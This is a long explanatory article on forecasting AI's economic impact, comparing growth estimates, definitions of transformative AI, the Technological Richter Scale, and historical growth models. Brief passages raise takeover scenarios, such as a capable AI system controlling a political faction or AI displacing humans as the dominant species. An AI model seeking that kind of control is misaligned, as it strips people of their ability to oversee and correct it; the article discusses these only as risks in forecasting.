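# Estimating how much advanced AI will change the world this century

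## What is being estimated and how far apart the estimates lie

Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters have tried for several years to estimate how much artificial intelligence will change the world. Most of them measure the change by economic growth, since statistical offices publish output figures every quarter and the records go back a long way. Governments also need these estimates because pension promises, tax codes and public debt all rest on some assumption about growth decades ahead. The published estimates range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of 30% a year. In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues still wrote in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that estimates of AI's effect on productivity "span orders of magnitude".

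Part of that gap is real disagreement about the future. Another part comes from comparing numbers that measure different things, and a few definitions can remove much of that part.

### Output, productivity and compounding

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the total for the whole world. Economists usually adjust for inflation before they compute growth. US GDP has grown by about 3% a year on average since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, and the world economy has grown at about the same rate since 1900.

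An economy can produce more because more people work, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because they get more out of both. Total factor productivity (TFP) isolates the last of these. It is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and its growth is the usual measure of technical progress:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

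Suppose output and capital both grow by 3% a year, labour grows by 1%, and capital earns 40% of income. TFP then grows by 3 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.2% a year. Labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour, grows faster, at about 2%, because each worker also has more capital to use. Economists could therefore correctly describe this economy's growth as 1.2%, 2% or 3%, depending on whether they mean TFP, labour productivity or output.

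Differences between rates are measured in percentage points (pp). If growth rises from 2% to 3%, it rises by one percentage point, although the rate itself is 50% higher.

Small differences in growth compound. An extra 0.07 percentage points a year makes an economy about 0.7% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, which is about four months of growth at a normal rate of 2%. An extra 1.5 percentage points a year makes it about 16% larger, which is seven or eight years of normal growth. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) uses "explosive growth" to mean that the world economy grows by 30% a year in total, and so doubles every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30 as it does today. Ten years of 30% growth would make the economy almost 14 times as large, an expansion that would take more than 130 years at 2%.

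It also matters whether the extra growth lasts. A level effect makes the economy larger but then leaves it growing at its old pace, while a growth effect makes it grow faster for as long as the effect continues. Arnon (2025) projects an almost pure level effect in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. AI's contribution to US productivity growth peaks at 0.2 pp in 2032, then fades as firms run out of profitable places to use it. US GDP ends up 1.5% larger in 2035 and 3.7% larger in 2075 than it would have been without AI, but the lasting addition to growth is under 0.04 pp a year.

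Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), in *Machines of mind*, expect AI to raise both the level of output and its growth rate. They suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that such work is about 60% of the economy, which raises the level of output by 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% over ten years. They then add one percentage point to annual growth for faster innovation. In their projection, output nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a rise of about a third in their baseline.

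### The published range

In November 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 such forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* and summarised 12 of them in detail. He places two works at opposite ends of the range. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them and arrives at a very small number. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model built at the research organisation Epoch AI, arrives at a very large one by simulating a loop in which investment in computing power leads to automation, which funds more investment. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh also modelled a path to full automation. Forecasts from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, fall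 between Acemoglu's and GATE's.

The table gives ten of Cunningham's 14 entries, ordered by size, with what each figure refers to.

| Source | Year | Annual figure | Horizon | Place | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | +0.07 pp | 10 years | US | TFP |
| Arnon | 2025 | +0.15 pp | to 2035 | US | TFP and GDP |
| IMF | 2025 | +0.2 pp | 5 years | Europe | Productivity |
| OECD | 2024 | +0.25 to 0.6 pp | 10 years | US | TFP |
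| ECB | 2025 | +0.29 pp | 10 years | Euro area | TFP |
| OECD | 2025 | +0.4 to 1.3 pp | 10 years | Countries most exposed to AI, such as the US and UK | Labour productivity |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | +1.5 pp | 10 years after widespread adoption | US | Labour productivity |
| Baily and colleagues | 2023 | +2.8 pp | First 10 of 20 years | US | Productivity and output |
| Korinek and Suh | 2024 | 18% in total | Full automation within 20 years | Model of an advanced economy | Output |
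| *GATE* | 2025 | 30% in total | by 2035 | World | GWP |

Ranking these numbers without the last three columns would be a mistake. The OECD's 2024 result for the United States is 0.25 to 0.6 pp of TFP growth, but its economists restate the same result as 0.4 to 0.9 pp of labour productivity growth. Acemoglu's ten-year total also depends on the measure. For TFP, it was 0.71% in the working paper that Cunningham lists and 0.66% in the published version, but MIT reports his estimate for GDP as 1.1 to 1.6%. The figures also vary by country. The OECD's 2025 study finds that several other large economies gain up to 50% less than the most exposed ones, because they have different industries and adopt AI more slowly.

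The last two rows need more caution than the rest because Cunningham lists them as "+18%" and "+30%" annual excess growth, but both are total growth rates from model scenarios. Ege Erdil, *GATE*'s lead author, has written that he does not predict 30% average growth in the United States over the next ten years. He accepts that the model produces such a figure with some reasonable inputs, but he expects that kind of growth to take longer.

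Goldman Sachs's 1.5 pp estimate is conditional too. It describes the yearly gain during a decade of widespread adoption, whenever that decade comes, and is not a prediction for the next ten years. The bank's economists forecast much smaller gains for specific years. In October 2023, they raised their forecasts of US growth by 0.1 pp for 2027 and 0.4 pp for 2034, as Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reported. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives three reasons: firms take time to adopt AI; ordinary forecasts already include some technical progress, so adding all of AI's contribution would count part of it twice; and underlying productivity growth has been slowing.

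Anton Shenk, a research associate at the think tank RAND, converts the spread into dollars in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers. He applies the growth rates from nine sources to US GDP, adding 2% of ordinary growth where a source gives only the extra, and finds that the gap between the forecasts nears a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) dollars by 2035. The figure makes sense only as a total over the whole period. If US GDP is roughly $31 trillion in 2026 and then grows by 30% a year, output over the ten years to 2035 adds up to about $980 trillion more than it would at 2%. In 2035 alone the gap is about $290 trillion, still several times what the US economy would produce that year at 2% growth. Shenk acknowledges that he applies Epoch's growth rate for the world economy to the US alone.

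Acemoglu's 0.71% is a total for ten years, while Korinek's 18% is a rate for one year, so the annual rates differ by a factor of about 250. Shenk mistakenly compares the two figures directly and calls the gap a 25-fold difference.

### Three questions inside every estimate

Even in the same units, the estimates are far apart. The gap comes from how they answer three questions: what AI will be able to do, how fast people and firms will adopt it, and how that will affect output and welfare. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) say that forecasts in this field unavoidably combine the first two, capability and diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy.

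Medical imaging shows why the answers can differ depending on whether one measures AI's capability, its adoption, its effect on GDP or its benefit to people. Shenk writes that AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists. If he is right, AI is already capable of the task, but a hospital that wants to use such a system still has to deal with device regulation, malpractice liability, insurance codes and state licensing boards, any of which may delay it for years. Even if every hospital adopted it, GDP might barely change, because reading images is a small part of all spending. Patients whose tumours doctors caught earlier would benefit in ways that GDP hardly measures.

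It is easy to confuse what AI can do with how widely it is used. A review of the debate over jobs by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption as one dispute. This is understandable, since both determine how soon the effects arrive, but it hides the possibility that few firms will use a very capable system. To avoid this confusion, Karger and colleagues told respondents that their survey's scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems might delay its use.

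Korinek and colleagues keep the parts separate in a model of the US economy. The user sets how many tasks AI affects, how widely AI spreads across them, how large the gain is on each task, and how far AI replaces workers or helps them. With three different sets of inputs, the model gives a 2030 GDP that is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these outcomes. The results show that people can share a theory of how the economy works and still publish very different forecasts. Experts also dispute which of the three questions causes most of their disagreement.

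Growth figures are worst at measuring changes in welfare. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation within twenty years, output grows by 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%, so most people's welfare would depend on who owned the machines and how governments shared out the proceeds. Acemoglu also points out that AI may create tasks with negative social value, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, and firms' spending on those still counts towards GDP.

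### From ten years to 2100

Most of the figures in the table cover a decade or less, and they are a poor guide to the rest of the century, partly because growth compounds. If AI adds 1.5 pp to annual growth from 2026, the economy will be 16% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise have been. If the extra growth then stops, the economy will still be 16% larger in 2100. If it continues until 2100, the economy will be about three times as large as it would otherwise have been.

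The short-run methods also hold much of the technology fixed. According to Karger and colleagues, several of these forecasts use task ratings based on judgements of what GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, could do with supporting software. Arnon allows for some improvement, with savings on labour costs rising from 25 to 40% over the coming decades, and projects to 2075. But he leaves out new products, new kinds of work and any effect of AI on innovation itself, which over fifty years could easily matter more than everything he counts. The IMF's economists cut their horizon to five years because, in Cunningham's summary, the task-based framework does not capture long-term transformation. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics.

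A small effect in the first decade is weak evidence against a large one later. Goldman Sachs notes that the electric motor and the personal computer raised productivity only when about half of the affected businesses had adopted them, more than a decade after their invention. If AI follows that pattern, the early data should show little effect, whatever its eventual size.

Estimates for the whole century tend to address a different question. Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), concerns the chance that GWP growth will exceed 30% a year at some time before 2100. His colleague Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a probability of roughly 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100 for AI that drives world growth to about 20–30% a year. Her numbers are old and contested, but they show how much one forecaster's answer can change with the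 date while her view of the technology stays the same. Someone who accepted her view could also accept a small estimate for the 2020s without contradiction.

### Methods of estimation

No single method covers all three questions and the whole century. Forecasters must first choose a measure, because GDP misses much of what people mean by a changed world. Some researchers use the history of steam power, electricity and the computer as a guide, or the much longer record of economic growth. For the next decade, economists mostly count the tasks that AI can perform and add up the savings. Growth theorists work out what would happen if machines could do nearly all work. Simulations such as *GATE* combine computing power, investment and automation in one model. In conditional forecasting, people assume a stated AI scenario and estimate what would follow. Surveys collect estimates from economists,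 AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Financial economists infer investors' expectations from interest rates and share prices. Expected-value calculations include human extinction and other catastrophes, as well as benefits that have no market price. Forecasters can then weigh the results against each other and revise them as data on adoption and productivity arrive.

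## Choosing a measure of impact

### Definitions of transformative AI

Forecasters who expect AI to change the world greatly usually speak of "transformative AI". *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for Open Philanthropy, defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns effects, so a system need not be conscious or able to do everything a person can. Software that only sped up science would qualify if the speed-up were large enough.

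Karnofsky admits that this leaves a great deal to judgement, so he adds a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. First, AI could be able to do all the work of the scientists behind another technology that causes such a transition. Second, it could be able to do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016. Third, an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself become the main cause of the transition. The first two conditions concern only what AI is able to do, so a system could meet the detailed definition even if few firms had adopted it and the world had changed little. Karnofsky concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other.

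In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser says many readers took the term to mean a much smaller change than he intended. He thinks talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" is partly to blame, since people who use that phrase usually mean a smaller change. To show the size he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. In his charts, the change after the Industrial Revolution is much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

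Ajeya Cotra turned the comparison into a growth rate. Annual growth in world output rose tenfold, from about 0.1% before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. Another tenfold increase from today's 2–3% would bring it to 20–30%, and at 20% the world economy doubles in just under four years. Cotra requires only that the software be able to cause this growth if people use it everywhere it is profitable. If governments banned such software from most industries, statistical offices could still measure growth of 3%, and the software might still count. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy leaves this condition out, so a forecast that used his definition could fail in a world where the same forecast came true under Cotra's.

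Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, find the earlier verbal definitions ambiguous and propose three grades of change. All three are practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo them. Because even the QWERTY keyboard layout is close to irreversible, they also consider breadth, the number of areas of life that change, and extremity, the size of the change. "Narrowly transformative AI" would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative AI" would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a general rise in productivity would be one sign of it. "Radically transformative AI" would change life as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

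These grades cover outcomes that Karnofsky would count as not transformative. They also give his term a new meaning, because AI with an impact on the scale of electricity's is "transformative" for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone but falls well short of it for him. Anyone comparing two published probabilities of transformative AI therefore has to check which event each author meant. The grades still depend on judgement, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone attach no numbers to breadth or extremity and grade a technology by its potential. A technology can therefore receive a grade before it has had much effect.

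### The Technological Richter Scale

In his book *On the Edge* (2024), Nate Silver, a statistician best known for his election forecasts, proposed a scale with more steps, the Technological Richter Scale (TRS). It starts at 1, a half-formed thought in the shower, and reaches 5 with products that matter in their own category, such as a leading brand of windscreen wiper. The upper half is the relevant part for AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Silver's descriptions in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

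| Level | Silver's description, in short | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | On the short list for technology of the year; disrupts its field, with some effects beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century; disrupts all of society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
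| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | A new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking over humans' position as the dominant species |

Agriculture is at 9, so Karnofsky's transformative AI would begin at about that level. Second Thoughts' blog post *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* uses the phrase "Richter 10.0 AI" and reserves the top level for something larger than the Industrial Revolution. Its only earlier example of a 10 is the rise of *Homo sapiens*.

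As on the earthquake scale, events at each level of Silver's scale are ten times as powerful as those at the level below and about ten times rarer. His labels fit the claim about rarity quite well, since they go from the year to the decade to the century. The next step would be the millennium, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, use the phrase "technology of the millennium" for an impact like that of the printing press. Their organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, has surveyed a panel of experts using Silver's scale, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how the experts' answers have changed.

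The claim about size is much weaker, because Silver never defines a unit. The unit matters even for earthquakes, because one step means ten times the ground motion but about 32 times the energy. Taken literally, his scale gives electricity, at 8.0, a hundred times the impact of Post-it notes, at 6.0. If electricity is an 8.9, the ratio rises to about 800, which is still far too low. Mowshowitz mentions a chatbot's estimate that microwave ovens, another 6, have saved $4.5 trillion worth of people's time. On that basis an 8 would be worth $450 trillion, so the answer depends entirely on which level-6 invention one starts from.

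The levels are safer to read as ranks, which matters when averaging forecasts. If someone gives AI a 50% chance of being a 6 and a 50% chance of being a 10, the average level is 8, the level of the internet. But if the scale is logarithmic, the expected impact is that of a 9.7.

A single level also spans a wide range of impact. By Silver's account, the top of level 8 is nearly ten times as powerful as the bottom. Goldman Sachs's estimate of extra annual growth, 1.5 pp, is ten times Arnon's 0.15 pp, so two people could agree that AI is an 8 and still disagree by nearly as much as these economists do. Mowshowitz ran polls to check Silver's placings, and electricity easily beat the internet and cars. The blockchain, which Silver puts in the 7s, lost badly to several 6s. Polls of one blogger's followers prove little, but they show that the placings are open to argument.

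In Mowshowitz's low case, which he calls "only internet big", models stop improving about one generation after GPT-4, and people spend a long time getting the most out of them. He thought in 2024 that AI would reach 8.0 even with no major improvements, and about 8.5 with the lower costs and better tools he was confident of. Only 45% of respondents to another of his polls agreed that models one generation after GPT-4 would make AI at least as big as the internet. He thinks substantial progress beyond that generation would take AI to 9 and almost inevitably on to 10, because AI that powerful could help to build something smarter than people. If he is right, there are hardly any outcomes between an impact as big as the internet's and a new epoch. An economist who expects AI to raise productivity steadily for decades would disagree, and they could not use the scale to settle the disagreement.

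A level also doesn't show whether the effect is good. Silver uses a separate chart for good and bad outcomes, and at level 10 he splits them evenly. Mowshowitz thinks the odds there are worse. A level can reflect what a technology might do as well as what it has done. Silver puts nuclear weapons at 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, although he accepts that their effect on daily life is not obvious. Mowshowitz still finds the scale useful for identifying where people disagree. He writes that most people who tell him AI will turn out fine are really predicting that it will stay below 10.

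### The case against GDP

Growth figures have a defined unit, but they may rise too late to be a good measure of impact. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that AI could settle humanity's future before it visibly affects world growth. He wants to forecast the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI's abilities would lead to both that event and faster growth, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. To speed up the world economy, firms would have to automate a large share of human work, which takes AI that is cheaper than people, as well as new products, robots and factories. One very smart system that cost a million dollars a day to run could automate little of that work, but it might be enough to control a political faction. Governments might also keep their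 best AI off the market, or AI persuasion tools might ruin public debate, without much effect on gross world product.

European colonisation is Kokotajlo's main precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while GWP still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity. GWP began to grow much faster only around 1850. In the comments on *Against GDP*, he concedes that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better guide than GWP, because growth should accelerate there first.

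He claims only that the point of no return and faster growth are loosely connected, not that the point of no return will certainly come first. This is a strong argument against watching GDP for a warning of dangerous AI. It matters less for an estimate of the total change by 2100, because a lag of a few years hardly affects the total, provided that growth does follow and people are still there to benefit from it. Growth might not follow if laws blocked it. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes the view that governments will keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine, so that people have very strong AI tools without all getting rich.

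Economists instead complain that GDP leaves out benefits people already receive. It counts consumer goods at the price people pay, so a free service adds nothing directly, however useful it is. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a buyer would have paid and what they do pay. Suppose 100 million Americans use a free AI tutor, and each would have paid $500 a year for it. Their surplus is $50 billion a year, or about 0.16% of a $31 trillion economy, and it does not appear in GDP. Acemoglu expects AI to take more than two years to add that much to productivity. If some of these people used to pay human tutors, GDP may even fall until they spend the money on something else.

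New products cause a similar problem. To separate growth from inflation, statisticians compare the price of the same item at two dates, but a new item has no earlier price. When a company starts selling the first drug for a previously untreatable disease, GDP rises by no more than the value of the sales, even if patients would have paid many times as much. Any later fall in the drug's price counts as growth, but the much larger gain from having a treatment at all does not. Statistical offices adjust for quality in goods such as computers by comparing a new model with an old one, but they can't do this for the first drug because it has no older version.

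Real GDP growth is ambiguous even when every good has a price at both dates. Suppose an economy spends $99 on ordinary goods and $1 on a single translation. AI then cuts the price of a translation to a tenth of a cent, and people order a hundred. At the old prices, output rises from $100 to $199, or by 99%. At the new prices, it rises from $99.001 to $99.10, or by 0.1%. If the price falls smoothly over many years and statisticians keep updating their weights, as the US statistical office does, they find total growth of about 2%. All three calculations are correct, but people live much as they did before, so the 99% figure is a poor measure of how much their world has changed. If AI makes a few things almost free, a forecast of 30% growth tells readers little unless the forecaster says which prices it uses.

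### The case for GDP

Kokotajlo acknowledges that GWP is concrete and easy to measure, but replies that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one. He also hopes for better proxies and agrees that the market value of the leading AI projects would be one. But vague definitions make forecasts hard to check. Kokotajlo expects the point of no return to be an extended period in which people gradually lose influence, so two people who disagree about whether it will come by 2040 may still disagree in 2040 about whether it has. Forecasters can't build a record of accuracy on such questions or use them to correct a model. Anyone can check a GDP forecast against official figures, which most countries compile by similar rules. Historians have also extended these figures back far enough to compare AI with steam power.

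The flaws of GDP also matter less for the largest claims. If statisticians missed half a percentage point of growth a year because of free services and new products, the error would be seven times Acemoglu's whole estimate of 0.07 pp, but it could not hide growth of 30%. Official statistics are therefore quite useful for testing a forecast of explosive growth, but almost useless for testing a forecast of a tiny effect.

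Changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution also show up in measures other than GDP. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot GDP and war-making capacity since 2000 BCE, and both rise sharply during the Industrial Revolution. But economic growth can lag such a change by decades. By Kokotajlo's dates, the Industrial Revolution began in 1760, some 90 years before world growth really picked up.

The right measure depends partly on who needs the estimate. A finance ministry forecasting its revenue should use GDP despite its flaws, because governments can tax wages and profits but not consumer surplus. A government worried about losing control of AI would need to track what the systems can do.

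### One outcome in each measure

If AI turns out to be exactly as important as electricity, its impact is hard to express as a growth rate. US GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, as Davidson notes in his report for Open Philanthropy, and the long-run rate did not visibly rise as electricity spread. Perhaps growth would have slowed without electricity. If so, AI with the same impact could mean several more decades of 2% growth, with no increase in the rate. The table shows this outcome in each measure.

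| Measure | AI as large as electricity | Where the conversion fails |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's comparison | Not transformative | Far smaller effects get the same answer |
| Cotra's threshold | Not transformative, if growth would stay far below 20% even with full use | Nobody observes growth under full profitable use |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's grades | Transformative, the middle grade | The same word has a different meaning for Karnofsky and Cotra |
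| Technological Richter Scale | Level 8 | The internet is also an 8, and no unit links a level to growth |
| GDP growth | Perhaps 2% a year per person, as before | The extra growth depends on an unknown path without AI |
| Consumer surplus | Very large | Nobody buys electricity as a whole, so no price reveals its full value |
| Kokotajlo's point of no return | No answer | The size of an economic effect does not settle who keeps control |

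## Comparing AI with past technologies and past growth

Someone who knows how much electricity raised growth, and how long that took, can use those figures as a first guess for AI and then adjust for the differences. This is reference-class forecasting, which starts from the typical result of similar past cases. A city planning a railway, for example, would start from the usual cost overrun on such lines and then consider how its own line differs. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) traces the idea to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found in 1979 that people forecast better when they supplement their knowledge of a case with the record of similar ones.

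Finding past developments that resemble AI is harder than finding railways that resemble each other. Most economists compare AI with single general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy and prompt further inventions. Others compare it with the arrival of farming and industry, when the growth of the whole world economy changed. The two comparisons give very different estimates of how much AI will change the world.

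### Steam, electricity and the computer

Economic historians measure a technology's effect with growth accounting, which adds the gain from using it to the gain from making it:

contribution to labour productivity growth = (income share of the new equipment × growth of that equipment per worker) + (output share of the industries that make it × their TFP growth)

Suppose income from steam engines makes up 2% of national income and the number of engines per worker grows by 10% a year, while engine makers produce 1% of output and their total factor productivity grows by 5% a year. Steam then adds 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. When a technology is new, both shares are close to zero, so even a major invention adds almost nothing to growth.

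*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) found that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after James Watt's engine. One reason, according to the IMF (2025), is that the industries using steam were at first a small part of the economy. Crafts (2021) later compared steam, electricity and information technology in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, and found that all three had big effects after a lag, which was long for steam and electricity. According to the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, he thought it "quite plausible" that AI would also take time.

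Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water mills, with one long rotating shaft driving machines that had to stand beside it. Wiring and small motors gave each machine its own power only in the 1910s. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line. Because factories had to be reorganized first, the productivity gains came about thirty years after the invention of electric power.

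Some past technologies took decades to spread. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, writes that American electrification took about 50 years, from the 1890s to the 1940s, and that automatic equipment took nearly a century to replace hand-operated telephone switchboards. He concludes that explosive growth is unrealistic because it would require businesses and consumers to adapt immediately. But his examples are better evidence of a delay than of a limit on AI's eventual effect, and a 50-year delay would still end well before 2100.

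Aghion and Bunel estimate AI's effect on growth by comparing labour productivity growth before and during two earlier technological waves, and assuming that AI will raise growth by the same amount.

| Wave | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) |
| Digital technology, US | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) |

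AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth (3.1 − 1.8) if it matched the effect of electricity, or 0.8 points (2.2 − 1.4) if it matched that of digital technology. Both figures are higher than the 0.68 points that Aghion and Bunel get by counting tasks. They expect the extra growth to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, so AI would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. After ten years, output would be roughly 14% larger than without AI in the electricity case and 8% larger in the digital case.

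The subtraction attributes everything that changed between two periods to one technology. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914–1920 to avoid the effects of the First World War, but Europe was still recovering from it in the 1920s. The result also depends on the baseline, since comparing each wave with the years after it would have given 1.7 and 1.2 pp. Cunningham records that Goldman Sachs's economists thought their own estimate of 1.5 pp was about the size of the boost that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. The same two precedents can therefore support estimates anywhere from 0.8 to 1.7 pp.

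Estimates also vary by country. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, bases his on recent investment in software, research and other intangible assets. He gets up to 1 percentage point a year for the United States but only about 0.3 for Europe, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, a notice for a 2026 talk.

Aghion and Bunel's start date for AI is harder to defend than their estimate of the size of its gains. They count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expect the gains in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put them in the early 2050s. For an estimate of the 2030s, the choice of start date could matter more than whether AI resembles electricity or the computer.

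### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread like earlier technologies, because several "speed limits" delay the economic effect of a new capability. Developers have to build products around it, firms have to change how they work, and both have to deal with regulation. A better model does not automatically shorten any of these steps.

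Their argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. In May 2026 they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916. They criticised the company for withholding the code and logs, but accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. They still expect AI to affect jobs slowly.

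Kapoor and Narayanan restated this position the same month in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them about jobs, citing average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. Those figures fit slow adoption, but early data are a poor guide to the eventual effect. Thompson disagrees with them about dangers, and they concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They think society can defend itself by becoming more resilient. If they are wrong about that, Kokotajlo's objection to GDP as a warning sign applies.

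The main reply to the economic argument is that AI can speed up its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, train the staff and draft the forms for a regulator. It also reaches customers over networks that already exist. How much this helps depends on how many steps AI can speed up. Suppose a thirty-year lag consists of ten years of technical work, ten of reorganisation and ten of regulation and bargaining. If AI makes only the technical work ten times faster, the lag falls to 21 years. To cut it to three years, AI would have to make the other two steps ten times faster as well. New firms with no old routines to change could avoid much of the reorganisation, and competition from them might push older firms to reorganise faster.

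### Growth over thousands of years

Steam engines, electric motors and computers all left people doing most of the work. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) accepts that general-purpose technologies change societies gradually, but argues that AI could also be a "revolutionary technology" if it eventually replaces human labour. In that case, the better precedents would be the few times when the growth of the whole economy shifted.

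*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) models these shifts directly. Hanson divides the last two million years into eras, each with its own constant growth rate, and fits this model to 54 estimates of world output. He prefers the version with three eras.

| Era | World output doubles every | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
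| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years, once fully under way | about 145 times |

If another era arrives and is again 145 to 250 times faster than the last, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

Hanson's forecast becomes much less precise when he changes the equation. His other version adds up four exponential curves, including an extra era between farming and industry in which output doubles every 58 years. The jumps between eras are then smaller, and the next doubling time could be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. This version fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. Across both versions, the forecasts range from 1.3 weeks to four years, a factor of 160, and the historical record gives little basis for choosing between them. Hanson's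 dates for the next transition include 2032, 2066 and 2072, but also 1963, 1976 and 1996, which have passed without one. In the abstract of the paper's final version, he writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, uses a single curve without separate eras. In his model, growth depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate of GWP = s × GWP^B

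Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant rate. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from data that begin in 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46% (2^0.55 = 1.46). Each doubling then takes only 68% as long as the one before, and all the doubling times together (1 + 0.68 + 0.68² and so on) add up to about 3.2 times the first. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and output reaches infinity on a definite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

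Roodman added random shocks to the model, partly in the hope of making infinite output possible rather than certain, but the probability of never reaching it, starting from 2019, is still only about 1 in 10^69. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model also gives even odds that world growth will reach 30% a year by 2043.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, Roodman treats the infinite output in his projection as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as something he expects to happen. Growth might accelerate again, most plausibly through AI, or output might collapse. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion in output turned into a crash.

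### Testing the long record

Both models rest on too few transitions to show how often they happen. Farming and industry are the only clear ones in human history, and Hanson gets a third only by counting the evolution of larger animal brains as an earlier era. Two transitions since 10,000 BCE come to one every 6,000 years, which would give roughly a 1% chance of another by 2100. But on Roodman's figures, world output has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BCE, and at 3% growth it will double about three more times by 2100. If transitions depend on the number of doublings, the chance is about one in three. Both estimates use the same two events, so the result depends on whether one measures the rate per year or per doubling of output.

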